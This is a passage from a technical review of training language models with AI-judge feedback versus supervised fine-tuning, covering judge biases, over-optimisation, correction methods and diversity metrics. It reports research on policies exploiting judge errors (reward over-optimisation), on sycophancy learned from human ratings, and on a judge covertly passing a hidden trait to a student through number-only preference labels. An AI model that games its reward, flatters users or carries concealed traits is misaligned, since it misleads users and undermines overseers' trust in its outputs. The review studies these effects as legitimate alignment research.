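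The gap affects which texts win. When the criteria and the full model disagreed about which paper in a group would be cited most, the full model's pick was the actual winner 4.4 times as often as the criteria's pick. For story upvotes, the ratio was 1.5. Spangher and colleagues also used both to rank stories written by language models, mixed with human ones. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a dialogue-heavy scene between a master and an apprentice first of 22 stories. The full model ranked a first-person account with no dialogue first, and each placed the other's top story around tenth. Over all the generated stories, the criteria emphasised escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model emphasised rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A policy trained on the criteria might well lose the qualities the full model emphasised, but Spangher and colleagues did not train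 one.

### How judges weigh the same qualities

Two AI judges can agree on most attributes of a pair of answers and still choose different winners. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, specificity and caution. They set aside two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, the judges split 8 to 11 over two plans for a home workout. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

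Cao and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts, with one weight per attribute. Each judge's weights were nearly the same on different halves of the data, but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to instruction-following than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who swaps one judge for another therefore changes the aims of the training, even if both judges assess each answer's attributes accurately.

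Agreement was weaker than the 85.9% average on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Some disagreements that look like differences of taste may therefore be errors about facts. In a small test, seven human raters also agreed more often on attribute comparisons (92.3%) than on overall choices (62.1%), though nearly all of the 23 cases were ones on which the AI judges had already disagreed.

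### Order, length and self-preference

Order bias is the easiest to measure. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself and then ranked the four models, it ranked the first-listed model highest in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed in 7.2%. The order was random, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position about 25% of the time. The human participants chose the first position 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. Developers usually deal with this bias by running the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, as Lee and colleagues did. But if order dominates the judge's choice, the two verdicts cancel out and the pair provides no training signal.

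A bias toward longer responses is harder to correct because people have it too. In the human experiment, each additional 100 characters in a model's opening response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Over whole conversations the multiplier was smaller, at 1.15, and about the same for people and GPT-4o. A judge with this bias will agree with human raters, so measuring agreement can't reveal it. A standard length penalty wouldn't suit every purpose either, since Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers were more verbose in one public data set and less verbose in another.

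Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Spangher and colleagues kept the judge's family out of their pool of story writers for this reason. They also found that their full model, built on Llama, rated Llama's answers to mathematics questions higher than other models' answers, and they removed Llama's answers. In RLAIF, if the judge adds the same bonus to everything the policy writes, the bonus cancels when GRPO compares answers within a group. The bias does harm when some of the policy's answers are closer to the judge's own style than others, because training then pushes the policy towards that style. A preference for predictable text is a related bias, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training barely changes it.

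### Simulated people

If an AI judge's general preferences are the problem, one could ask it to judge as a particular person would. To test this, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI behaviour. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

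The overall ranking of the four models was almost the same as with real people, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the models' estimated strengths. Predictions for individual participants were much less accurate. GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% after holding its own. Chance would give 25%, and people matched their own choices 68.8% of the time. An AI judge may be good enough to identify which of several models people like best on average and still be a poor source of the single-answer labels that training needs.

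The simulated users also behaved differently from the people they imitated. On a scale from 1 to 10, their sycophancy towards the chatbot averaged 3.41, against 1.18 for real users, and the naturalness of their writing averaged 2.27, against 7.28. An AI model assigned these scores, so the exact sizes of the differences should be read with some caution. The simulated users' messages were also far more alike, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. They tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income, while only real participants brought up abortion or immigration to the UK. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used simple role-play instructions, so newer simulators may do better.

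### Traits that pass through the labels

A judge can also influence the policy in ways unrelated to the quality of the answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to continue sequences of random-looking numbers, five times for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, with instructions saying that it loved cats. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much more probable the numbers were under these instructions than under neutral ones. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

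After DPO on 30,000 such pairs, the student's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.47 points higher than a control model's. Reversing the labels lowered it by 7.87 points. SFT on the preferred sequences alone raised it by only 0.90 points, though with a third as many examples. In some cases a second round of training strengthened the effect. The pairs contained only numbers, so nobody reading them would have noticed anything.

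Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per comparison, but picking a best and a worst from five continuations allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The effect was weak for pandas, and the student and the judge were the same model, which earlier work had found to strengthen this kind of transfer. Most importantly, the researchers built the labels from the judge's token probabilities and made only preliminary tests with a judge that states its choice in words. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden trait, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary judges pass one on.

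### Training hard against a judge

The faults described so far matter most in long training runs, because the policy has more chances to find answers that the judge overrates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual way to detect this. Researchers plot both the score from the reward model used in training and the score from a separate reference as the policy moves away from its starting point. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign of over-optimisation.

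Mahmoud and colleagues produced such curves for medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. They also calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

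| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | peaks at 0.293 at step 200, then loses 25% of its gain by step 450 | still rising at the end, 0.316 |

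Although the agreement rate was 82.9%, the panel considered about two thirds of the medical policy's newly earned credit undeserved by the end of training. The judge made ordinary mistakes. It credited an answer that contained only one of two required elements, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific point.

Applying the rubric correctly did not solve the problem. In the medical run with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. It is easier to list what a good answer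 should contain than to list every way it could become bloated or misleading.

The fall was steeper for stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to write fiction using online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to label. They rated the policy with a larger reference model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. One judge, which reasoned before deciding, agreed with the reference on 83.2% of story pairs before the policy's training began. The policy trained with this judge reached an Elo rating of 803 under the reference, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. An untrained version of the judge agreed with the reference on only 60.0% of pairs, but the policy trained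 with it was slightly ahead at step 460, with a rating of 542.

Other judges in the study learned to give a verdict without reasoning. They agreed with the reference less often, but policies trained with them reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. Still, agreement on a fixed set of pairs looks like a poor way to choose a judge for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) suggests also counting how often a judge gives several answers to a prompt the same score, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores.

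In all these curves, AI models stand in for human readers, so the fall could be due to bias in the reference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a judge's fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down and cannot make it fall while the other curve rises. That holds only if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. If the reference gives long answers lower scores, its curve would fall as the answers grew longer, even if readers welcomed the extra detail. HealthBench offers a partly independent check on the medical policy, since physicians wrote its criteria, but there is no comparable check for the stories.

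Developers can delay the decline or stop training before it begins. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found the same early peak and rapid fall in health and finance, and delayed the fall by repeatedly refining the rubrics against varied, high-quality answers. To find a stopping signal in the policy itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had it write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very close to it.

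### Correcting the judge with human labels

The main response to these problems is to use a small set of human labels to learn how the judge errs, then allow for those errors in training. One option is to adjust the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts but learned new weights for them from labelled examples. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels from each data source, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges on which they compared the two methods. When the criterion is narrow and labels are plentiful, fine-tuning can improve a judge much more. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) raised a small judge's average macro-F1 on six yes-or-no criteria from 74.5 to 90.4. The best of three much larger models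 without such training scored 78.6.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, leave the judge as it is and correct the training loss. They assume a large set of pairs with AI labels and a smaller set with human labels, which they treat as the true standard. The AI judge labels the human set as well, so its bias can be estimated there and subtracted:

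$$L_{\text{corrected}}=L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}}-\left(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small}}-L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

Suppose a policy has a DPO loss of 0.50 on a large set with AI labels. On a small set with both kinds of label, its loss is 0.52 with the AI labels and 0.60 with the human ones. The AI labels therefore understate the loss by 0.08, and adding this to the large-set loss gives a corrected loss of 0.58. Training minimises the corrected loss, which removes the reward for agreeing with the judge where human raters disagree with it.

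The human-labelled answers in the small set may come from a different model than the answers in the large set. To correct for this, the first method weights each pair in the small set by its probability under the large set's model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the probability under the model that wrote the pair is unknown, it has to be estimated. The first method also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. A second method works without this formula. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, and subtracts the judge's bias in the same way.

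For both methods, Xia and colleagues prove limits on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one available. These limits depend on the judge's bias, the error in the weights and the complexity of the policies considered. The second method is also statistically efficient, meaning that with enough data, no other regular estimator using the same information is more precise. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, both methods did better than simply mixing human and AI labels, and came close to training on human labels alone.

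The weights could become extreme for long answers. As in the earlier DPO example, a 2.5% difference per token grows to a factor of about 140 over 200 tokens, so a pair of such answers would have a weight of nearly 20,000. A handful of human labels could then dominate the correction. The procedure for the second method limits extreme weights, but this lets some bias back in.

A small set of human labels also can't show how much the judge overrates a rare trick. A set of 500 labelled pairs contains 1,000 answers, so a trick that appears in 1% of them turns up only about ten times. If training later makes the trick common, or produces a new one, developers will need fresh human labels on the policy's current answers.

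Correcting a judge to match human ratings also makes it reward whatever the raters reward. Participants in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after Kirk and colleagues allowed for length and other traits, and the models they had fine-tuned on human preferences were more sycophantic than the original model. A judge corrected to match those ratings would train the policy to be sycophantic.

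## Does training on AI judgements beat supervised fine-tuning?

Training on AI judgements usually improves an SFT model, but some of the best-known gains came from comparisons with SFT on mediocre example answers. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that people preferred policies trained on AI labels to the SFT models they started from. In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that SFT alone did as well or better when a stronger model wrote the examples. Later studies mostly use the two methods in sequence and measure how much training on AI judgements adds when the SFT examples are already good.

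### What human raters preferred

Lee and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 Extra-Small and used the much larger PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Human evaluators then ranked several policies' answers to the same request, without ties.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |
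| AI labels from a judge of the policy's size, preferred to SFT | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by a judge of the policy's size, preferred to SFT | 74% | 66% |

The table shows no statistically significant differences between AI and human labels. For harmless dialogue, evaluators marked each answer separately because many were equally safe and hard to rank. They judged 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on AI labels.

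Training on AI judgements beat SFT even with a weak judge. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, yet a policy trained on its labels beat the SFT model 68% of the time. When the same judge scored the policy's outputs directly, without a reward model, evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the label-trained one 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the direct-scoring judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the improvement couldn't have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

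Length may explain part of these preferences, because both kinds of reinforcement learning made answers longer. Lee and colleagues report that their policies still beat the SFT model after they corrected for length. On another data set, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement after the same kind of correction.

The baseline is a bigger problem. For summaries, the SFT model had learned from human-written summaries of Reddit posts. These were easy to improve on, since evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to them 79% of the time. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues did no task-specific SFT and used a general instruction-tuned model as the baseline. The dialogue figures therefore measure how much AI feedback improved that model, but don't show how well SFT on good dialogue answers would have worked.

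### A better teacher

Sharma and colleagues tested this directly. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. They then trained several open models in three ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the judge.
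3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score was the percentage of comparisons the evaluated model won.

After SFT on GPT-3.5's examples, DPO raised the win rate of every base model, in some cases by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained much less than the others. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this AI-feedback pipeline for every base model. The same happened with Claude as teacher, judge and evaluator. When the strong model both wrote the SFT examples and judged the pairs for DPO, DPO added little or nothing.

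Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback in earlier open-source work came almost entirely from using a weaker model as the teacher than as the judge. Developers fine-tuned their models on data sets full of GPT-3.5's answers, then trained them on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage looked powerful because it was the first time GPT-4 had influenced the model.

The base model also mattered. To test whether Llama 7B had gained so little because its answers made poor training pairs, Sharma and colleagues trained it on pairs from Mistral 7B, a stronger model, and trained Mistral on Llama's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral's was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Llama seems to have been less able to learn from preferences, whichever model wrote the answers.

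These main experiments used DPO, so they don't show whether an online algorithm, one that keeps generating new answers, would have done better. A smaller test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. On Mistral 7B, PPO improved the SFT model by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. Sharma and colleagues put the advantage of using GPT-4's answers for SFT at roughly 20 points. They suspect that PPO would have done better with a larger computing budget, so the test is only weak evidence about online methods in general.

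They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, where the gains over SFT are well documented. People paid to write thousands of answers may not put much care into each one, even though they can recognise a thorough answer. Human data, including the Reddit summaries, therefore have a built-in gap between the quality of the written answers and the quality of the judgements.

### When imitation wins

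One of the explanations that Sharma and colleagues offer uses a bandit problem, a simplified setting in which a policy picks one of a fixed set of actions and receives a reward. There are 100 actions, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's choices centre on about the 80th percentile and the student's on about the 40th. For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For AI feedback, the student samples 500,000 pairs of its own actions, a judge that never makes a mistake labels the better one in each pair, and a reward model learns from the labels. The resulting policy is the one that maximises the learned reward r minus the KL penalty:

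$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the feedback policy improves on the student but gets a clearly lower average reward than the SFT policy, even though the feedback comes from a perfect judge.

The formula shows why. The exponential factor multiplies the probability that the student already gave an action, so an excellent action that the student almost never takes stays rare. A rough calculation makes the dependence clearer. Suppose that the student's choices follow a bell curve centred on rank 40, with standard deviation σ, and that each step up the ranking adds 0.025 to the reward. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves it without changing its width, and the new centre is

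$$40+\frac{0.025\,\sigma^2}{\beta}=40+0.25\,\sigma^2$$

With σ = 10, the policy moves to rank 65, well short of the teacher. With σ = 13, it moves to 82 and overtakes the teacher. When the student's answers vary more, the judge has a wider range to compare, and the gain grows with the square of the spread.

Halving β would take the narrower student to rank 90, but the reward model would have almost no data on actions that far out. Ranks above 80 are at least four standard deviations from that student's centre, so only about 30 of the million sampled actions would come from there. Sharma and colleagues make the general point that a weaker penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the learned reward.

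Under this model, feedback should beat imitation when the student's own samples include answers better than the teacher's typical ones. The choice of metric should also matter, because the SFT policy is more spread out than the feedback policy. One very bad answer can lower an average score a lot, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate.

However, the bandit doesn't explain all of the experiments. In the language-model runs, each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, so when GPT-4 was the teacher, the data included many answers better than the student's. DPO still added almost nothing, probably because GPT-4 as judge nearly always preferred the GPT-4 answer, so the labels would have carried much the same information as the example answers.

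### What a fair comparison holds equal

The dispute suggests several conditions for comparing the methods. The teacher and the judge should be equally strong, or the method with access to the better model may win for that reason alone. Both methods should use the same prompts and similar amounts of compute, counting the compute used to write examples and make judgements. Sharma and colleagues point out that a comparison can take more compute than an example answer, because the judge has to read two complete answers. The evaluator should be a person or a model that served as neither the judge nor the teacher.

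Sharma and colleagues' central comparison meets the first two conditions but not the last, because GPT-4 was teacher, judge and evaluator. They argue that using one model as judge and evaluator favours AI feedback, since DPO trains directly on the preferences that decide the score, and that this makes SFT's success more surprising. But an evaluator from the teacher's model family may also favour answers that imitate the teacher's style, which would help SFT. An evaluation by people or by a third model would be needed to tell which bias is larger.

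Comparisons need to account for tuning as well as compute. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but used a single learning rate and a single β for every DPO run. The researchers in the next two studies tuned the reinforcement learning or DPO stage and used one fixed recipe for SFT. In all three studies, the method that received more tuning came out ahead. The stopping point can matter just as much. Raychev and colleagues found with stories that a policy can peak and then lose most of its gains as training continues.

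### Feedback after good examples

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested what AI feedback adds after fine-tuning on a strong teacher model's answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 varied instructions, which cost about $40, and fine-tuned two smaller models on the answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each fine-tuned model then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself. The answers with the best and worst average results became a preference pair for DPO.

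In the main version, the judge compares two answers using a third, from DeepSeek-V3, as a reference. The judge can use the reference to check facts and see how a successful response handles the request, but it is not ground truth, since a different answer could be just as good. The instructions have to explain how to use the reference. Shi and colleagues tested this separately with 11 open models as judges and GPT-4o's answers as references. Average agreement with human labels was 79.1% with their reference-guided instructions and 73.7% with their best instructions for judging without a reference. Agreement was only 74.0% when they added the reference to an earlier prompt that gave little guidance.

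The trained policies were evaluated on AlpacaEval, with scores adjusted for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. OpenAI models compared each answer with one from GPT-4.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
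| SFT, then DPO on word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with a judge that sees no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with a judge that sees the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The full procedure beat SFT alone by 16.5 to 21.2 points. When the judge didn't see the references, DPO still achieved 70% to 87% of that gain, depending on the model and benchmark.

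This result contradicts the simplest reading of Sharma and colleagues, that feedback helps only when the judge is stronger than the teacher. Here the judge was a small model that had just learned from the teacher's answers and was much weaker than the teacher. SFT left the student far behind DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. For Llama, the feedback stage reduced the gap from 30.9 points to 11.7 on AlpacaEval and from 52.7 to 36.2 on Arena-Hard. Apparently, a student that has seen one good answer to each prompt can still learn a lot from comparing its own attempts.

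Several differences could explain why DPO added so much here and so little in 2024. Shi and colleagues compared the student's own answers with one another, so the labels reflected the student's actual mistakes. They also chose the best and worst of five answers, which gives a clearer contrast than two random samples, and averaged many comparisons, which reduces the judge's noise. However, Sharma and colleagues found that pairs of two student answers worked less well than pairs with one teacher answer. The newer base models may also respond better to preference training, as Mistral did compared with Llama 7B. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

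Shi and colleagues' comparison is fair in some respects, since both stages used the same instructions and the evaluators were neither the judge nor the teacher. But the feedback stage used 300,000 student answers and 600,000 comparisons on top of the SFT. With a similar budget, an SFT model could have learned from several DeepSeek-V3 answers per prompt, and five per prompt would have cost about $200. It is doubtful that this would have helped much, because in an experiment with Llama 7B, Sharma and colleagues found that SFT improved quickly with the first examples and then barely changed between 10% and 100% of their prompts. But they added new prompts, and several answers to the same prompt might teach the model something different.

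The results also confirm how much the teacher matters. SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers beat DPO applied directly to the starting model with a specialised reward model in three of the four comparisons, and came close in the other. When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, SFT scored 28.7 on AlpacaEval, down from 53.9 with DeepSeek-V3. This 25-point drop is larger than any gain from feedback in the table. With the weaker teacher, the reference-guided judge still raised scores to 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard. Nearly all of the Arena-Hard gain depended on the references, since the reference-free judge reached only 41.7, one point above SFT.

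Little of this evidence concerns creative work. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark instructions into four categories, including creative tasks. Showing the judge the reference helped both models substantially with coding and mathematics. In creative tasks it helped Llama considerably and Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use for open-ended requests and that a model needs more extensive post-training to benefit from them. The breakdown compares judges with and without references, so it does not show how far either beats SFT on stories or poems. The story-writing experiments by Song and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues, described earlier, also compared judge-based methods with one another.

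References also need care in creative writing because the judge is told to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This is a reasonable way to prevent padding in factual answers. But if the reference for "Write a metaphor about time" describes a river, the instruction could lead the judge to mark down an equally good metaphor about a glacier.

### Reinforcement learning without a judge's opinion

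The word-overlap row in the table serves as a control because its reward only counts the words and word pairs that an answer shares with the reference, without judging quality. On Arena-Hard, this reward still produced about 60% of the full gain over SFT for both models, but on AlpacaEval it produced only 10% to 13%. Some of the apparent benefit of AI judgement may therefore come from training on the policy's own scored answers, regardless of the source of the scores.

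Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, study this more systematically. They take an ordinary SFT data set and use its example answers as the basis of a reward. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. An embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, processes each answer and the example answer. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

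$$r(y,y^*)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

Here y is the policy's answer, y* is the example and E is the embedding model. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

Both methods learn from the same prompts and examples, but the similarity reward gives credit for answers close to the example and the SFT loss does not. If the example says that time is a river, "time flows like a stream" gets almost the full reward. The reward still penalises an answer that compares time to a glacier, so the policy has more freedom in its wording than in its choice of idea.

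On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT on the INFINITY data set, 26.3% after reinforcement learning with the similarity reward, and 30.7% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning, the sequence that Shi and colleagues also used. The reward came from a simple embedding model that had only 33 million parameters and read only the first 512 tokens of an answer.

Wang, Wong and Belkin also report results on 18 other benchmarks, most of them with answer keys. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training with the similarity reward and no SFT beat SFT on 12 to 16 of the 18. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it beat SFT on 13 with one data set and 9 with the other, and using a larger embedding model raised those counts to 15 and 12.

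These counts make the method look better than it is, because SFT often damaged abilities the starting model already had. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.4 before training, 65.0 after reinforcement learning and 57.0 after SFT on the data set TULU, so reinforcement learning won by leaving the score almost unchanged. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 both before and after reinforcement learning with the small embedding model on the same data, whereas SFT raised its score to 65.2. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher than the reinforcement learning runs. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods, but a lower rate for SFT might have preserved more of the model's knowledge.

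The AlpacaEval results are better evidence for open-ended tasks, and they suggest that reinforcement learning can help even with a crude reward. Compute is again unequal, since the policy must generate 800,000 answers for each pass through 100,000 prompts, while SFT only processes the examples. The comparison also can't show how much a good judge would add, but the results of Shi and colleagues are more useful for that. On AlpacaEval, their judges added 11 to 19 points beyond word overlap, which suggests that judgement matters a lot for the kind of quality that benchmark measures.

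### Questions on which people disagree

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies SFT and reinforcement learning to questions whose answers can depend on who is asked. Its method, MultiRole-R1, trains a model to reason from several people's perspectives before it answers. In the first stage, the model invents roles with conflicting opinions on a question and writes several lines of reasoning for each role. The researchers keep the answer that each role gives most consistently and join the reasoning of three roles into one long example. SFT on 2,700 such examples, produced without a stronger teacher model, teaches the model the format.

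The second stage uses GRPO. The reward combines accuracy with a bonus for varied reasoning:

$$R=\delta R_{\text{acc}}+(1-\delta)R_{\text{div}}$$

The accuracy term checks the model's answers against an answer key. For some of the data, such as questions about public opinion, the correct answer depends on the role. The reward is therefore verifiable even though the material is subjective, so the study provides no direct evidence about an AI judge's opinions. It does show how much of the gain comes from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning when both follow the same plan.

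Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6 points, crediting 8.3 to SFT and 6.6 to GRPO. These add up to 14.9, so they can't be shares of the total. The table instead averages the detailed results over four sets of subjective questions, covering social bias, public opinion, ethics and cultural differences in inference, for two models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

| Training | Qwen-7B accuracy | Qwen-7B diversity | Llama-8B accuracy | Llama-8B diversity |
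|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.3 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| No training, forced to think longer | 60.5 | 81.9 | 66.2 | 83.9 |
| SFT | 66.0 | 82.1 | 69.6 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 66.5 | 63.6 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy | 70.5 | 85.1 | 72.0 | 86.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the diversity bonus | 70.3 | 86.6 | 73.0 | 92.1 |

SFT accounts for roughly three quarters of the total improvement in accuracy, 16.7 points out of 21.0 for Qwen and 9.0 out of 12.3 for Llama. The researchers got more than 60% of SFT's gain for both models without any training, by replacing the marker that ends the starting model's thinking with a sentence telling it to consider another role's perspective. SFT probably taught the models to do something they were already capable of, which fits the small size of its data set.

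GRPO for accuracy added 4.5 points to SFT for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. These gains may overstate the value of reinforcement learning, because the SFT examples came from the model's own most consistent answers, while GRPO used the answer key. A fairer baseline would be SFT on examples whose answers matched the key. The diversity bonus made little difference to accuracy on these questions, lowering it slightly for Qwen and raising it by one point for Llama.

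DPO added only about half a point for either model. Inferior labels probably don't explain this, since the DPO runs also used ground truth. DPO's fixed pairs may have become outdated as the policy changed, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Sharma and colleagues found the reverse order when they compared DPO with PPO, so neither result supports a general ranking of the algorithms.

Qwen's diversity score fell from 82.1 to 63.6 after DPO, but this score only measures how varied the words, structure and connections are within a single chain of reasoning. A model could score highly and still reach the same conclusion every time. The high values in the table's last row are also partly due to the bonus, which rewards this same score during training.

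### Quality, variety and convention in one experiment

MultiRole-R1 measures more of what a developer would want to know than the other studies do. It compares SFT with two other methods, reports a form of diversity, and tests whether a model can reproduce the opinions expected of particular groups. On the public-opinion questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.6% before training to 43.1% after SFT, 47.2% after GRPO with an accuracy reward, and 49.1% when a diversity bonus was added. But the reward came from an answer key, and matching a group's opinion in a multiple-choice question is a limited test of whether a model follows human conventions.

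Lee and colleagues use human ratings but have a weak SFT baseline. Sharma and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Wang, Wong and Belkin have stronger or more closely matched baselines but rely on AI evaluators to judge open-ended quality. None of these studies compares SFT with AI feedback on a task without ground truth and also measures both how much the answers vary and how well they fit human conventions. The effects on variety and convention must therefore be inferred from separate experiments, which use different models, tasks and definitions of diversity.

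## How is the diversity of a model's outputs measured?

The diversity score in the MultiRole-R1 study measured variation within a single chain of reasoning. Most researchers instead compare whole answers, and their results depend on which answers they compare and what they count as a difference.

Researchers measure diversity for a single prompt by sending it to a model many times, often between 16 and 50, and comparing the answers. They measure diversity across prompts by comparing answers to many different prompts. The two measures can give different results. For example, if a model always compares time to a river, love to a fire and hope to a candle, its comparisons vary across prompts but not for the same prompt. Scores across prompts are mainly useful for comparing models on the same set of prompts, because much of the variety comes from the prompts.

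Measured diversity also depends on sampling settings. A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. If two models were sampled at different temperatures, a difference in their diversity may have nothing to do with training.

### Wording

The oldest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" together contain six two-word n-grams, of which four are different, so their distinct-2 score is 4/6, or 0.67.

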